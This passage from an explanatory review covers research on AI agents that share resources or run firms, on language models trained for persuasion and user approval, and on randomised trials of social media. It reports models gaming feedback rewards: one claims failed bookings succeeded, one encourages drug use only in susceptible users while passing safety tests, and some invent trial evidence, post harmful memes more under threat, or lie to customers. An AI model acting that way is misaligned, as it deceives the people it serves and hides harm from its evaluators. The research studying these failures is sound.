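Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, and one can reasonably object to that. A nurse who watches silly videos after a night shift may know exactly what she is doing. If she says in a survey that she ought to have read a book, she may just be giving the usual answer. If a company decides that on reflection she wants fewer videos, it has replaced her judgement with its own. Denton and colleagues raise the same worry and add that standards of well-being differ between people and cultures. They don't want one fixed idea of long-term welfare to replace what users prefer in the moment.

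The objection that limiting a feed is paternalistic applies only to harm that users do to themselves. Limiting a feed because it spreads rumours about a user's neighbours protects the neighbours, so it isn't paternalistic. Maximising engagement isn't a neutral policy that leaves the choice to the user, either. When a user means to stop after five items but views ten, one of her preferences has already been overridden, and the platform helped to choose which one.

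The least intrusive answer is to let users decide in advance. Some platforms let people put break reminders into their own feeds, and a platform could also ask how long someone wants to stay and help them keep to it. The nurse could decline both. This works less well for someone who can't foresee the harm, such as a pupil who doesn't know that an easy answer today will mean lower marks in the summer, and schools often overrule pupils about such things. The case for overruling adults is much weaker, partly because the company would need its own measure of their well-being, which would be another proxy that leaves something out.

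## Experiments in which AI agents share a resource or run firms

Economic models have to assume how fishermen and companies will behave. Since 2024, researchers have also put language models in these roles, given them a lake, a battery or a business to run, and recorded what they did. Researchers can repeat a simulated year with one rule changed, which is impossible with a real fishery, but nobody's livelihood depends on the simulated fish.

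### A lake that regrows every month

The best-known of these experiments is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five copies of one language model share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how many tons to catch. The catches then become public, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can fish again. A run lasts at most 12 months.

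The five agents can take 50 tons of fish a month from a full lake indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. An agent that takes its 10-ton share every month catches 120 tons in a year. If each agent takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and each ends the year with 20. Even a selfish agent therefore catches six times as much by holding back, as long as the others do too.

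Most groups still emptied the lake. Piatti and colleagues also tested a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute, using the same arithmetic. In their main results, eight of the 13 models failed to make the resource last 12 months in any of 15 runs, and usually lost it within a month or two. The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 8 of 15 runs (53%). Its success rate fell to 33% when a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare.

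Many of the 2024 models probably failed to foresee where their catches were leading, so greed doesn't seem to be the main reason for the collapses. Agents conserved much better when the prompt contained one extra sentence, which Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues quote in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), saying that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource would shrink the next month. That amount was the sustainable catch, which the agents otherwise had to work out for themselves. Fishermen in the open-access model, by contrast, may understand how fishing affects the lobsters and still gain nothing by sparing them.

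### Draining a shared battery

When agents empty a lake, they may have chosen badly, or no choices could have prevented it. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these explanations by calculating what a good planner would have done. In their simulation, four copies of a model each manage a small electricity user that has power to spare by day and too little at night. Together they need 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night from a shared reserve. The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and, like the lobster population, renews fastest when it is half full.

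Each agent is instructed to keep its own supply going throughout the run. The prompt includes a warning that heavy use can reduce the whole group's future capacity, but no instruction to conserve. The agents can't talk to one another. They can switch off flexible demand to use less of the reserve, or contribute some of their daytime surplus to it.

All three models tested kept the reserve healthy when it could renew by at least 11 kWh per round. When it could renew by at most 9.17 kWh, 29 of 30 runs drained it almost completely. The agents then had to draw emergency power from the grid, at least 93% of it in the second half of the 24 rounds. The agents that overdrew early also went short later, so the simulation concerns delayed harm to those who use the reserve.

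The table shows how far the reserve falls, on average, below half full, the level at which it renews fastest. The first three rows are calculations. The planner chooses for all four users together, while the self-interested users each choose for themselves. When each round counts 5% less than the one before, service ten rounds away counts 60% as much as service now. At 10%, it counts 35% as much.

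| | Renews by at most 10 kWh | Renews by at most 9.17 kWh |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planner, later rounds marked down 5% each | 0% | 0% |
| Self-interested users, 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Self-interested users, 10% | 36% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13% | 39% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 24% | 46% |
| Grok-4.3 | 36% | 58% |

The planner's result shows that the agents could have avoided the depletion. More surprisingly, the second row shows that selfishness alone didn't cause the depletion. In the lobster bay, new boats arrive until nobody makes a profit, but here the same four users need the reserve again in the next round, so even a selfish user who is moderately patient has reason to protect it. The language models instead depleted it about as much as selfish users who care much less about later rounds.

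That doesn't prove that the models discount the future. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve renews could produce the same pattern. The agents also saw only the current state of the reserve and no record of what the others had taken. With more reasoning, Gemini's shortfall in the harsher case fell from 46% to 10%, but GPT's and Grok's barely changed.

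### Large groups and imitation

Many more than four or five agents might share a website or a power grid. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, mention a case in which AI companies' web crawlers, competing to download training data, accidentally took down some small code-hosting sites. They had each model write a strategy in words and then turn it into a program, so that the programs could play one another in groups of up to 256 without further calls to the model. Half the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group, and half for one that served the agent itself.

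One of their three games shows why group size matters. Each player either keeps one unit or contributes it to a pot, and the game doubles the pot and divides it equally. A player who contributes gets back half a unit from that contribution in a group of four, but only a thirty-second of a unit in a group of 64. In both cases, the group as a whole gains one unit from each contribution.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of anyone who had earned more. In a game about a renewable resource, groups of four reached 91% of the possible welfare, where 0% is the worst outcome and 100% the best. Groups of 64 reached only 15%, and about four-fifths of their users had chosen selfish strategies by the end. In the game with the pot, welfare was 65% in groups of four and 4% in groups of 64.

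Even when all 64 agents in the resource game used strategies that Gemini had written to serve the group, they reached only about half of the possible welfare. The imitation result depends more on its assumptions, because the simulated users copy whatever succeeds and have no laws, reputations or loyalties to restrain them. Like the open-access model, it describes what happens without such restraints.

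### Agents that write their own laws

Real fishing communities often make rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let GovSim's agents do the same. After each harvest, they could propose laws written as short computer programs, for example to cap catches or fine members who took too much. Software tested each proposal, the agents voted, and any law with a majority took effect in every later round. Each agent also had to catch seven units of fish a round or live on its savings, and an agent that could do neither left the game for good.

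When the lake had plenty of fish, the community lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving in 21 of the 40 runs that had no laws and 30 of the 40 that had them. This is encouraging but weak evidence that laws help, since the difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Laws made little or no difference when the lake shrank. In one version, the supply over all 12 rounds was just enough for five agents if they saved fish from the good early rounds. Only 2 of 40 communities managed this, with or without laws. In the harshest version, the lake could eventually sustain only 28 units a round, enough for four agents but short of the 35 that five needed. Just one of the 40 communities with laws kept all its members from starving, and none of those without laws did. Success rose to 11 of 40 when the agents reasoned for longer before acting, and also when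 they began with a treasury of 100 units to share.

The agents often proposed laws that would expel a member, but rarely passed them. Rehm put different versions of one such law to a vote. It got 8% of votes when the expulsion was immediate and the ballot named the agent to be expelled, and 55% when the expulsion would happen in some later round and the ballot named nobody. Most voters on the later expulsion described it in their own words, so they hadn't overlooked it. This is a small example of how a harm can become acceptable when it comes later and its victim isn't named, although expelling a member may also save the rest if the lake can't feed everyone.

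### Whether newer models conserve better

Newer models seem to conserve better when the main difficulty is understanding the lake. In Rehm's well-stocked lake without laws, the fish lasted all 12 rounds in 29 of 40 runs, while the resource lasted in 25 of 195 runs in the main results of the original GovSim. The comparison is rough because Rehm used only the fishery, where the 2024 models had done better than in the pasture or the river.

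The improvement is much less clear when an agent can gain at the others' expense. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents share a pool that doubled each round. When the agents had equal powers, both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 sustained the pool in every run. The payoffs made this fairly easy, since a dollar taken from the pool was worth a third of a point to the taker, while a dollar left there was worth a quarter of a point to each agent. Borah then made one agent a "king", who moved last and could take everything that remained. GPT-4o still sustained the pool in all five runs, but GPT-5 did so in none.

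The prompt can also matter as much as the model. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim without letting the agents talk. Agents prompted to predict what the others would do collected 207 units in total, while agents prompted to work out a division of labour from the situation they could all see collected 400. An apparent difference between the models in two studies may therefore be due to their prompts. Many of the 2026 experiments also used small, cheap models such as GPT-5.4 Mini, so they provide little evidence about the strongest ones.

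### Eight firms in one market

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests the strongest models of the experiments in this section. It puts eight AI systems in charge of eight identical firms, each with $500,000 in cash, which compete for the same customers for 500 simulated days. Every week, each AI can change its firm's prices, stock, advertising, research and capacity. It sees its own accounts but only public information about its rivals.

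Yan and colleagues measure one AI's effect on the others by running the market again with fixed operating rules in place of that AI. The other seven AIs still run their firms and can react to the change. Between the two runs, the difference in the result of that AI's firm is its private gain, and the difference in the other seven firms' combined result is its effect on rivals. The figures are averages over three versions of the economy, in thousands of dollars.

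| AI in charge | Its own firm | Seven rivals together | Whole market |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +132 | −221 | −90 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +116 | +350 | +467 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +23 | +134 | +157 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +14 | −98 | −84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −53 | +109 | +56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −55 | −518 | −573 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −327 | −131 | −458 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −460 | −180 | −640 |

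Of the four AIs that did better for their own firms than the fixed rules did, two left rival firms worse off and two left them better off. A firm that chose its AI by profit alone would slightly prefer Sol to Astra, although the two had opposite effects on rivals. The eight firms together still lost money with Astra in the market, so Astra's positive total means that they lost less.

The rivals' losses don't measure social harm, because customers can gain what a firm loses. If a firm cuts its price by a dollar and a rival has to match it, the dollar that the rival loses on each sale goes to a customer. Economists call this a *pecuniary externality*, and it is a normal part of competition. By contrast, when coal smoke damages someone's lungs, nobody receives what the victim loses. CEO Arena counts only the firms' money, not customers' welfare, so Sol's market may have been better for society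 than the table suggests. It may also have been worse, because Sol spent heavily on advertising, and customers gain little if adverts only move them from one similar product to another.

The gains of Astra's rivals are just as ambiguous. Yan and colleagues suggest that these firms did well mainly because they cut spending by more than they lost in sales. One of them spent less on innovation in all three versions of the economy, which may have left its customers with a worse product.

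The experiment also used only three versions of the economy. Sol's firm gained in all three, but the market's total fell in two and rose in one. Of the 56 effects that one AI could have on another, only four were larger than their usual variation between runs. Yan and colleagues say they would need many more runs to calculate useful margins of error.

The score also has a short horizon. It counts cash and stock at day 500 but not customers' goodwill, technical knowledge or unfinished projects. A firm that ran down its reputation to raise cash would therefore score higher than one that protected it.

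### A subsidy that changes what an agent learns

CEO Arena does not include pollution, but a simpler simulation in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) does. An agent moves along a line towards a goal. It can go fast and pollute heavily, go slowly and pollute moderately, or take a detour that removes some of the existing pollution. The agent benefits only from arriving quickly. A second party, called the principal, is harmed by the pollution, which builds up over time.

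The agent uses Q-learning, not a language model. It keeps a running estimate of how much total reward each action leads to from each position, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Without a subsidy, it learned to go fast, and pollution accumulated. Helou then had the principal pay a flat subsidy for each detour, large enough to make up for the reward the agent lost by taking it. The agent learned to take detours early on, pollution fell, and the combined welfare of the two parties rose.

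The subsidy worked by making a different action more rewarding to the agent, which remained as selfish as before. If the fast route is worth 10 to the agent and the detour 7, any payment above 3 is enough to make it take the detour. Helou also proves that a principal who doesn't know these values can find the necessary payments by trial and error and then use them to steer the agent, as long as the agent learns reasonably well and visits every situation often enough.

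The result supports the case for pricing external costs, but the conditions were favourable because the party harmed by the pollution was present, knew about it and could afford to pay. Future people meet none of these conditions. Unlike the coal tax, a subsidy makes the victim pay the polluter.

### Harm under threat of removal

An agent can also harm other people without benefiting its owner. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), Sakib, Haque and colleagues had ten language models play investors who choose an internet meme about a news event and a community to post it in. Popular posts earn points. Some memes are harmful, including slurs, mockery of disabled people and invented claims about public figures. The prompt warns that moderators may remove harmful posts. In a high-pressure version, it also tells the agent that it will be out of the market unless it earns enough.

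This threat raised the share of harmful choices in all ten models, by about 15 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's share rose from 39% to 61%. The agents made more harmful choices from the first round, before they had lost anything. Several models also became less likely to mention the harm in their stated reasons. GPT-5.1 mentioned the harm for every harmful choice without the threat, but for only 43% with it.

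The harmful memes often had the highest potential score, but moderators removed about 30% of them, and once this risk was included they were the worse choice on average for every event. When the ten models competed in one market, the three that chose the fewest harmful memes took the top three places. Choosing harmful memes is therefore a failure of direct alignment as well as social alignment, so an owner who wanted points would have reason to fix the agent.

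Sakib and colleagues also conclude that punishment doesn't deter the agents, which chose harmful memes in 63% of rounds that followed a removal and in 35% of rounds that followed no removal. Harmful posting remained common after removals, but these figures don't show that removals increased it, because the models that post the most harmful memes also have the most memes removed. If one agent always posted harmful memes, another never did, and neither reacted to punishment, every removal would be followed by another harmful post even though removals had no effect.

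### Whether agents respond to the payoffs or the story

All the experiments with language models describe a situation in words and treat the agents' choices as a response to it. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, found a case where the description didn't match the actual rules. They put 540 agents in groups of four and told each group that it shared a limited stock of materials that grew back. In one version, each agent also had a personal reserve of 50 units, paid 20 units in costs in each of eight periods, and dropped out if the reserve reached zero. To survive, it had to take an average of at least 13.75 units a period.

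The program, however, always granted every request in full. The shared stock could never run out for good, and its level affected nobody's payoff, so an agent could have taken as much as it liked without harming anyone. When Downes and colleagues later asked the agents how much they would take if the others took various amounts, none of the 540 chose the maximum in every case. Between 22% and 32% of the agents with a personal reserve went bankrupt, depending on the model. The Claude agents took an average of 13.4 units, just short of what they needed. They seem to have acted out a story about a threatened common resource and sacrificed themselves for a group that was in no danger.

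The agents could not have known that the danger was false, so restraint was a sensible response to what they had read. They also took some account of their payoffs. Two of the three models changed their stated plans when they had a reserve to protect. In the version without reserves, Claude agents took much more in the final period, when there were no later periods to hold back for. Downes and colleagues accept that their environment contained no real conflict between individual and group interests, so it can't show how agents would behave in one.

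Even so, the result makes it risky to treat GovSim or the shared battery as a forecast. Models' training data probably includes a lot about overfishing, and a prompt about a lake may lead them to repeat how such stories usually go. Small changes in wording can also have very large effects. When Rehm added a sentence about duty to the community, 91% of agents in the harshest conditions voted for their own expulsion, compared with 2.5% after a sentence about self-interest.

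Acting on the description could also cause harm outside a simulation. An agent that manages a well may keep pumping because it was told that the aquifer is full, even as its own readings fall. Downes and colleagues propose a better test, in which agents can't take more than the stock contains and the stock can really collapse. Changing only those rules, and not the description, would show how much the agents respond to what actually happens to them.

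## Experiments that train language models for sales, votes and engagement

A company that uses a language model can train it further on whatever wins customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models this way and found that as the models became more popular with a simulated audience, they usually became somewhat less honest. The title comes from an essay by Scott Alexander in which the god Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone give up something they value.

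### How the training worked

The two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, are free to download. Each wrote sales pitches for electronics products on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each task, there were 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. Their instructions were to write persuasive text that stayed true to the source.

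GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 characters. One was Dorothy from Kansas, who loves playing with her dog Toto. Each character read two messages about the same item, wrote down some thoughts and picked one. The characters couldn't check a sales pitch against the product's real description.

In the simpler method, *rejection fine-tuning*, the model writes two pitches for a product, each preceded by reasoning, and the audience votes. El and Zou discard the losing pitch and train the model to make the winning pitch and its reasoning more likely. The other method, *text feedback*, also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 characters in the audience wrote. Written comments can include details that a vote doesn't, such as that a pitch was vague about the battery.

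Both methods use an objective that leaves out truth, so they neither reward false claims as such nor penalise them. In the mathematical models, this kind of omission can lead to harm.

### Reading the results

El and Zou measured the gains by having each trained model compete against its untrained version on the test items, so a win rate of 50% means no gain. They measured the harms by having GPT-4o answer a yes-or-no question about every message. All figures in the table are percentages. RFT stands for rejection fine-tuning and TFB for text feedback.

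| | Qwen before | Qwen RFT | Qwen TFB | Llama before | Llama RFT | Llama TFB |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales: win rate | 50 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: win rate | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
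| Social media: win rate | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The paper's abstract reports increases of 6.3% in sales, 4.9% in vote share and 7.5% in engagement. These figures are percentage points of win rate above 50%. Every customer had to buy one of the two products, so total sales couldn't grow. If the rival seller trained its model the same way, the two equally good models would split the customers and the gain would disappear, but any added dishonesty would remain.

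For two of the three tasks, the abstract also combines results from different training runs. The 6.3% sales gain comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama trained with text feedback. In the run that produced the 6.3% gain, deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. The 4.9% election gain also comes from Llama, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populist language come from a Qwen run that gained only 2.4 points. The social media figures, including a 188.6% rise in disinformation, all come from a single run.

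Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, but often from a very low level. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation, from 0.91% to 1.43%, was a change from about 9 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 15, which could easily be chance, and its sales barely rose. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose from about 17 posts to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Llama's disinformation fell by 29% with text feedback while its engagement rose, but it still produced more disinformation than Qwen did after Qwen's increase.

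The labels are also broader than the criteria used to assign them. A message counts as "disinformation" if it contains a number missing from the source, so an invented quotation without any numbers would not count. In one example, a post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article gave it as at least 78. A pitch counts as misrepresentation if it recommends, justifies or minimises unfair or deceptive conduct. A pitch can lie about a phone case without doing any of those, so the true rate may be higher. Whether populist language is harmful is a political judgement.

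Dishonesty seems to have contributed little to the gains. With text feedback, Llama's share of flagged pitches rose by 0.32 percentage points. Even if each of those extra pitches had won over the entire audience, they would have added less than 0.2 points to a gain of 5.9. A seller who removed false claims could probably have kept most of the gain, unless much of it came from exaggerations that GPT-4o didn't flag. The "bargain" in this experiment therefore seems to be more a by-product of careless training than a trade-off the seller had to accept.

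### Other audiences, simulated and real

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The gains were larger on average, but harm rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons between a trained model and its untrained version, down from 18 with the original characters. Misrepresentation and populist language increased in every comparison, while disinformation in elections didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

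El and Zou also tested real people. Participants saw two descriptions of each of 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback, and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The significance test overstates the certainty of this result because it treats the 925 answers as independent, although only 38 people gave them. The experiment also confirms only the seller's gain, since participants didn't buy anything or find out whether the descriptions were accurate.

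*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured both persuasion and accuracy as 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models. In one part of the study, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most, and the person received that one. For the open models tested, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

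Training the same models instead to imitate earlier persuasive conversations, which is closer to El and Zou's simpler method, raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points and had no detectable effect on persuasion. Instructing a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either. The most persuasive models made more factual claims, and more of those claims tended to be wrong. This again suggests that the falsehoods were mostly a by-product. They may still do lasting damage, because people retained 36% to 42% of the change in their opinions a month after talking to GPT-4o.

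### Training on a thumbs-up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already reported worse behaviour in a chatbot trained on users' ratings. The researchers trained another small Llama model over several rounds. In each round, language models played the users, and their ratings of the chatbot's replies served as the reward.

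In one setting, a user wants to book a ticket but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentions it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In other settings, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, left out the dangers of a risky choice, and agreed with extreme political opinions. Most of these responses could get a good rating right away but harm the user later.

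Most people wouldn't reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of the experiment in which only a few users did. A chatbot that encouraged everyone to take drugs would get bad ratings from nearly all of them. To get the best ratings, it had to identify the few users who would reward encouragement and encourage only them. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, training produced a chatbot that encouraged those users to take drugs and behaved properly with everyone else.

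An average hides harm that falls on a small share of users. A company that sampled 100 conversations might find two bad ones, or none. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model. El and Zou's figures are similarly limited, because they count bad messages but don't show who believes them.

The descriptions of the susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify. The model still targeted these users when Williams and colleagues removed those hints. Similar harms appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), about three times as many as the Llama model has. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers accept that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic.

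*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a milder result from a live service where users could mark a reply with a "Love" reaction. Three versions of a model were trained with no, moderate or heavy weight on predicted Loves, and each answered at least a million prompts. Users gave more Loves as the weight increased, but the heavily weighted version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. This is more of a nuisance than a danger, and less serious than the flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. But a count of reactions would not reveal harm to a small group of susceptible users.

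### Inventing evidence to win a trial

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a much larger increase in false claims than El and Zou did. They trained models on criminal trials from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The model in training played the prosecutor and had a fixed list of evidence, so invented evidence was fairly easy to spot. Another model played the juror and stated a probability of guilt after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability.

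Before training, a model with 4 billion parameters moved a sceptical juror, who starts at 10%, up by an average of 49 percentage points, and one with 8 billion moved the juror up by 37. After 100 steps of training, both averaged 86. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. For example, in a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained model cited surveillance video from a pub. The models also invented more when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained for. A model with 14 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, but Wei and colleagues did not test much larger models.

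False claims probably helped in this experiment, unlike in the other two studies. Wei and colleagues found that invention and misrepresentation were among the tactics most strongly associated with a larger rise in the juror's belief. But the juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, and there was no defence lawyer to object to the video. The experiment therefore shows what training does when lies work and nobody checks them, which is sometimes the case for online shoppers but rarely for real jurors.

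Some of the invented claims may have been mistakes. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether a claim was true, later versions were worse than earlier versions at recognising invented claims.

### Remedies

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to make the prosecutor honest. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt reduced their use by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one before training, but the effect faded during training. Training the models first on 614 clean examples also helped for a while. Another version learned to detect invented claims almost perfectly but used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

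Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from it for each kind of forbidden tactic that a judging model detected. The sceptical juror's belief can rise by at most 0.9, so one detected tactic removed a third of the largest possible reward. The penalty, combined with clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, cut forbidden tactics by 72% in the smaller model and 61% in the larger one. Pressure on the juror fell more than distortion of the facts.

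The penalty made the models less persuasive. Training with it increased the average rise in belief by 31% and 49%, compared with about 76% and 132% without it, from slightly different starting points. An owner who cares only about persuasion would therefore leave the penalty out unless the law or customers made false claims expensive. The coal tax has the same problem, and the penalty also works only if false claims are detected. Because the same model set the penalties and measured the result, some of the improvement could come from the trained models hiding false claims better. That is less likely because people who checked 30 trials agreed with 95% of the judging model's verdicts.

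Remedies that don't change the reward can also backfire. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harm but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. They also used a model to remove harmful conversations before training. With this filter, the chatbot in the booking task stopped lying about the booking but began to talk users out of their trips.

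Two other papers from 2026 are more encouraging. *Agent Bazaar* trained a model with 9 billion parameters to behave well in simulated markets, which raised its score for "economic alignment" from 0.47 to 0.79, the highest of 20 models. GPT-5.4 scored 0.38, and larger models didn't reliably score higher. The score compares each model with the best of those tested, so it doesn't measure safety in real markets.

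*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) put 18 models in customer-service roles and first checked that each knew what the customer was owed. The company had a financial reason to refuse the customer, but nobody told the models to lie. On average, they lied in about a quarter of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in more than half. In a smaller experiment with open models, training for honesty reduced lying, and training that favoured the company did not significantly increase it, although longer or stronger training might have had a larger effect.

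### What the experiments isolate and what they omit

El and Zou compare the same model on the same task before and after training, so the training must have caused any change too large to be chance. It is less clear whether the audience's choices caused the change, because El and Zou don't report results for a model trained on randomly chosen pitches. Such a model might also have become less faithful to the source. The other experiments help to fill this gap. Behaviour changed when Wei and colleagues changed the reward, and in Williams and colleagues' work, the harmful behaviour occurred with the users who rewarded it.

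All of these audiences judge a message soon after reading it. A real customer who ordered a silicone watch case because of an invented detail, as in one of El and Zou's examples, might later return it, write an angry review and never come back. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can recognise invented claims and punish them. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act also prohibits deceptive commercial practices. OpenAI's training service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train a model on election material, though it accepted the sales and social media material.

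The customer-service experiment comes closest to including reputation, because the simulated customers remember earlier cases. Those who began with little trust came to trust Claude Opus 4.8 more and DeepSeek-V4-Pro less. But the researchers wrote the rule for how trust changes, so this doesn't show how quickly real customers would notice deception. Customers who began with high trust were much easier to deceive, so a company with a good reputation may be able to mislead people for longer before it suffers.

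Reputation would do less to limit the other harms. A voter who believes an invented statistic has no product to return, and the people who suffer from a bad policy may not have read the message. Researchers would have to follow voters and their neighbours for years after the election to measure such losses, but El and Zou's simulation ends after each voter makes one choice.

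## Randomised trials that compare benefits now with costs later

In trials with real people, researchers can keep measuring after the first choice. In a randomised trial, they give a product to some people at random and later compare them with people who went without it. Random assignment matters because people who choose a product differ from people who don't. If heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than light users, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or they may have turned to it because they were already lonely. When access is assigned at random, the two groups start out about equally lonely, so a large difference a month later probably comes from the chatbot.

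A trial can also measure what people choose separately from what benefits them. Researchers can ask users how much money they would want for giving up an app, pay some of them to give it up, and ask everyone about their well-being a month later. The amounts show how much people want the app, and comparing the two groups' well-being shows how giving it up affected people. A company's usage records mostly provide the first kind of evidence, because they show who came back to the app.

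Most of these trials report their results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of the spread in people's scores. A gain of 0.26 SD would move the middle student in a group of 100 past about ten others.

### A month without Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2018 trial in which economists paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. The typical user wanted about $100 to do this. The economists randomly chose whom to pay from 1,661 users who would accept less than $102. Those who left gained about an hour a day, and spent more time with friends and family but also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported slightly higher well-being (0.09 SD). After the payments ended, they used Facebook about 23% less than the comparison group.

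A rise of 0.09 SD would move the median person past only about four of 100 others, so Facebook was doing these people little harm on average. Giving it up also had a real drawback, because they knew less about the news. Still, people had demanded a good deal of money to give up Facebook, even though doing so left them a little happier on average.

Habit and weak self-control may explain part of the gap. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song followed about 2,000 smartphone users for 12 weeks. Some were temporarily paid to cut down on social media, and they continued to use it less after the payment stopped, as one would expect if use is a habit. Others got an app that let them set their own daily limits, and they reduced their use by about 16% without being paid to. People who always stopped when they meant to would have no reason to set limits. Allcott and colleagues fitted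 these responses to an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Even without that model, people's willingness to set limits suggests that many real users, like the hypothetical ones Kleinberg and colleagues described, intend to stop sooner than they do.

### What engagement ranking selects

Trials in which people leave Facebook can't isolate the effect of ranking, because those people lose their friends' photographs as well as the algorithm that ranks them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, isolated the ranking by comparing two feeds for the same person. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed.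 Each user then rated both sets, mixed in random order. Strictly, this is an audit rather than a trial, because nobody was assigned to use either feed over time. But since the same user rated both feeds, the differences between them can't be explained by angry people choosing to follow angry accounts.

The algorithm picked tweets that were more partisan (by 0.24 SD) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies (also 0.24 SD). Among political tweets, the largest difference was in how much anger the writers expressed (0.75 SD). After reading the tweets the algorithm picked, users felt worse about the other side (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own.

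Users also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Across all tweets, they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 SD, so engagement was a passable proxy for what they wanted. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the service when the algorithm ranks their feed, so the measure the company could see most easily supported using the algorithm, even though users did not prefer its selection of political tweets.

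Milli and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, ranking by what users say they want, on the roughly 20 tweets that each person had rated. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Such a feed may be more pleasant for the reader without being any better for people who vote differently. Among tweets that users liked equally, choosing the less hostile ones reduced hostility without narrowing the range of views, at least in this small pool.

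### Whether a feed changes political attitudes

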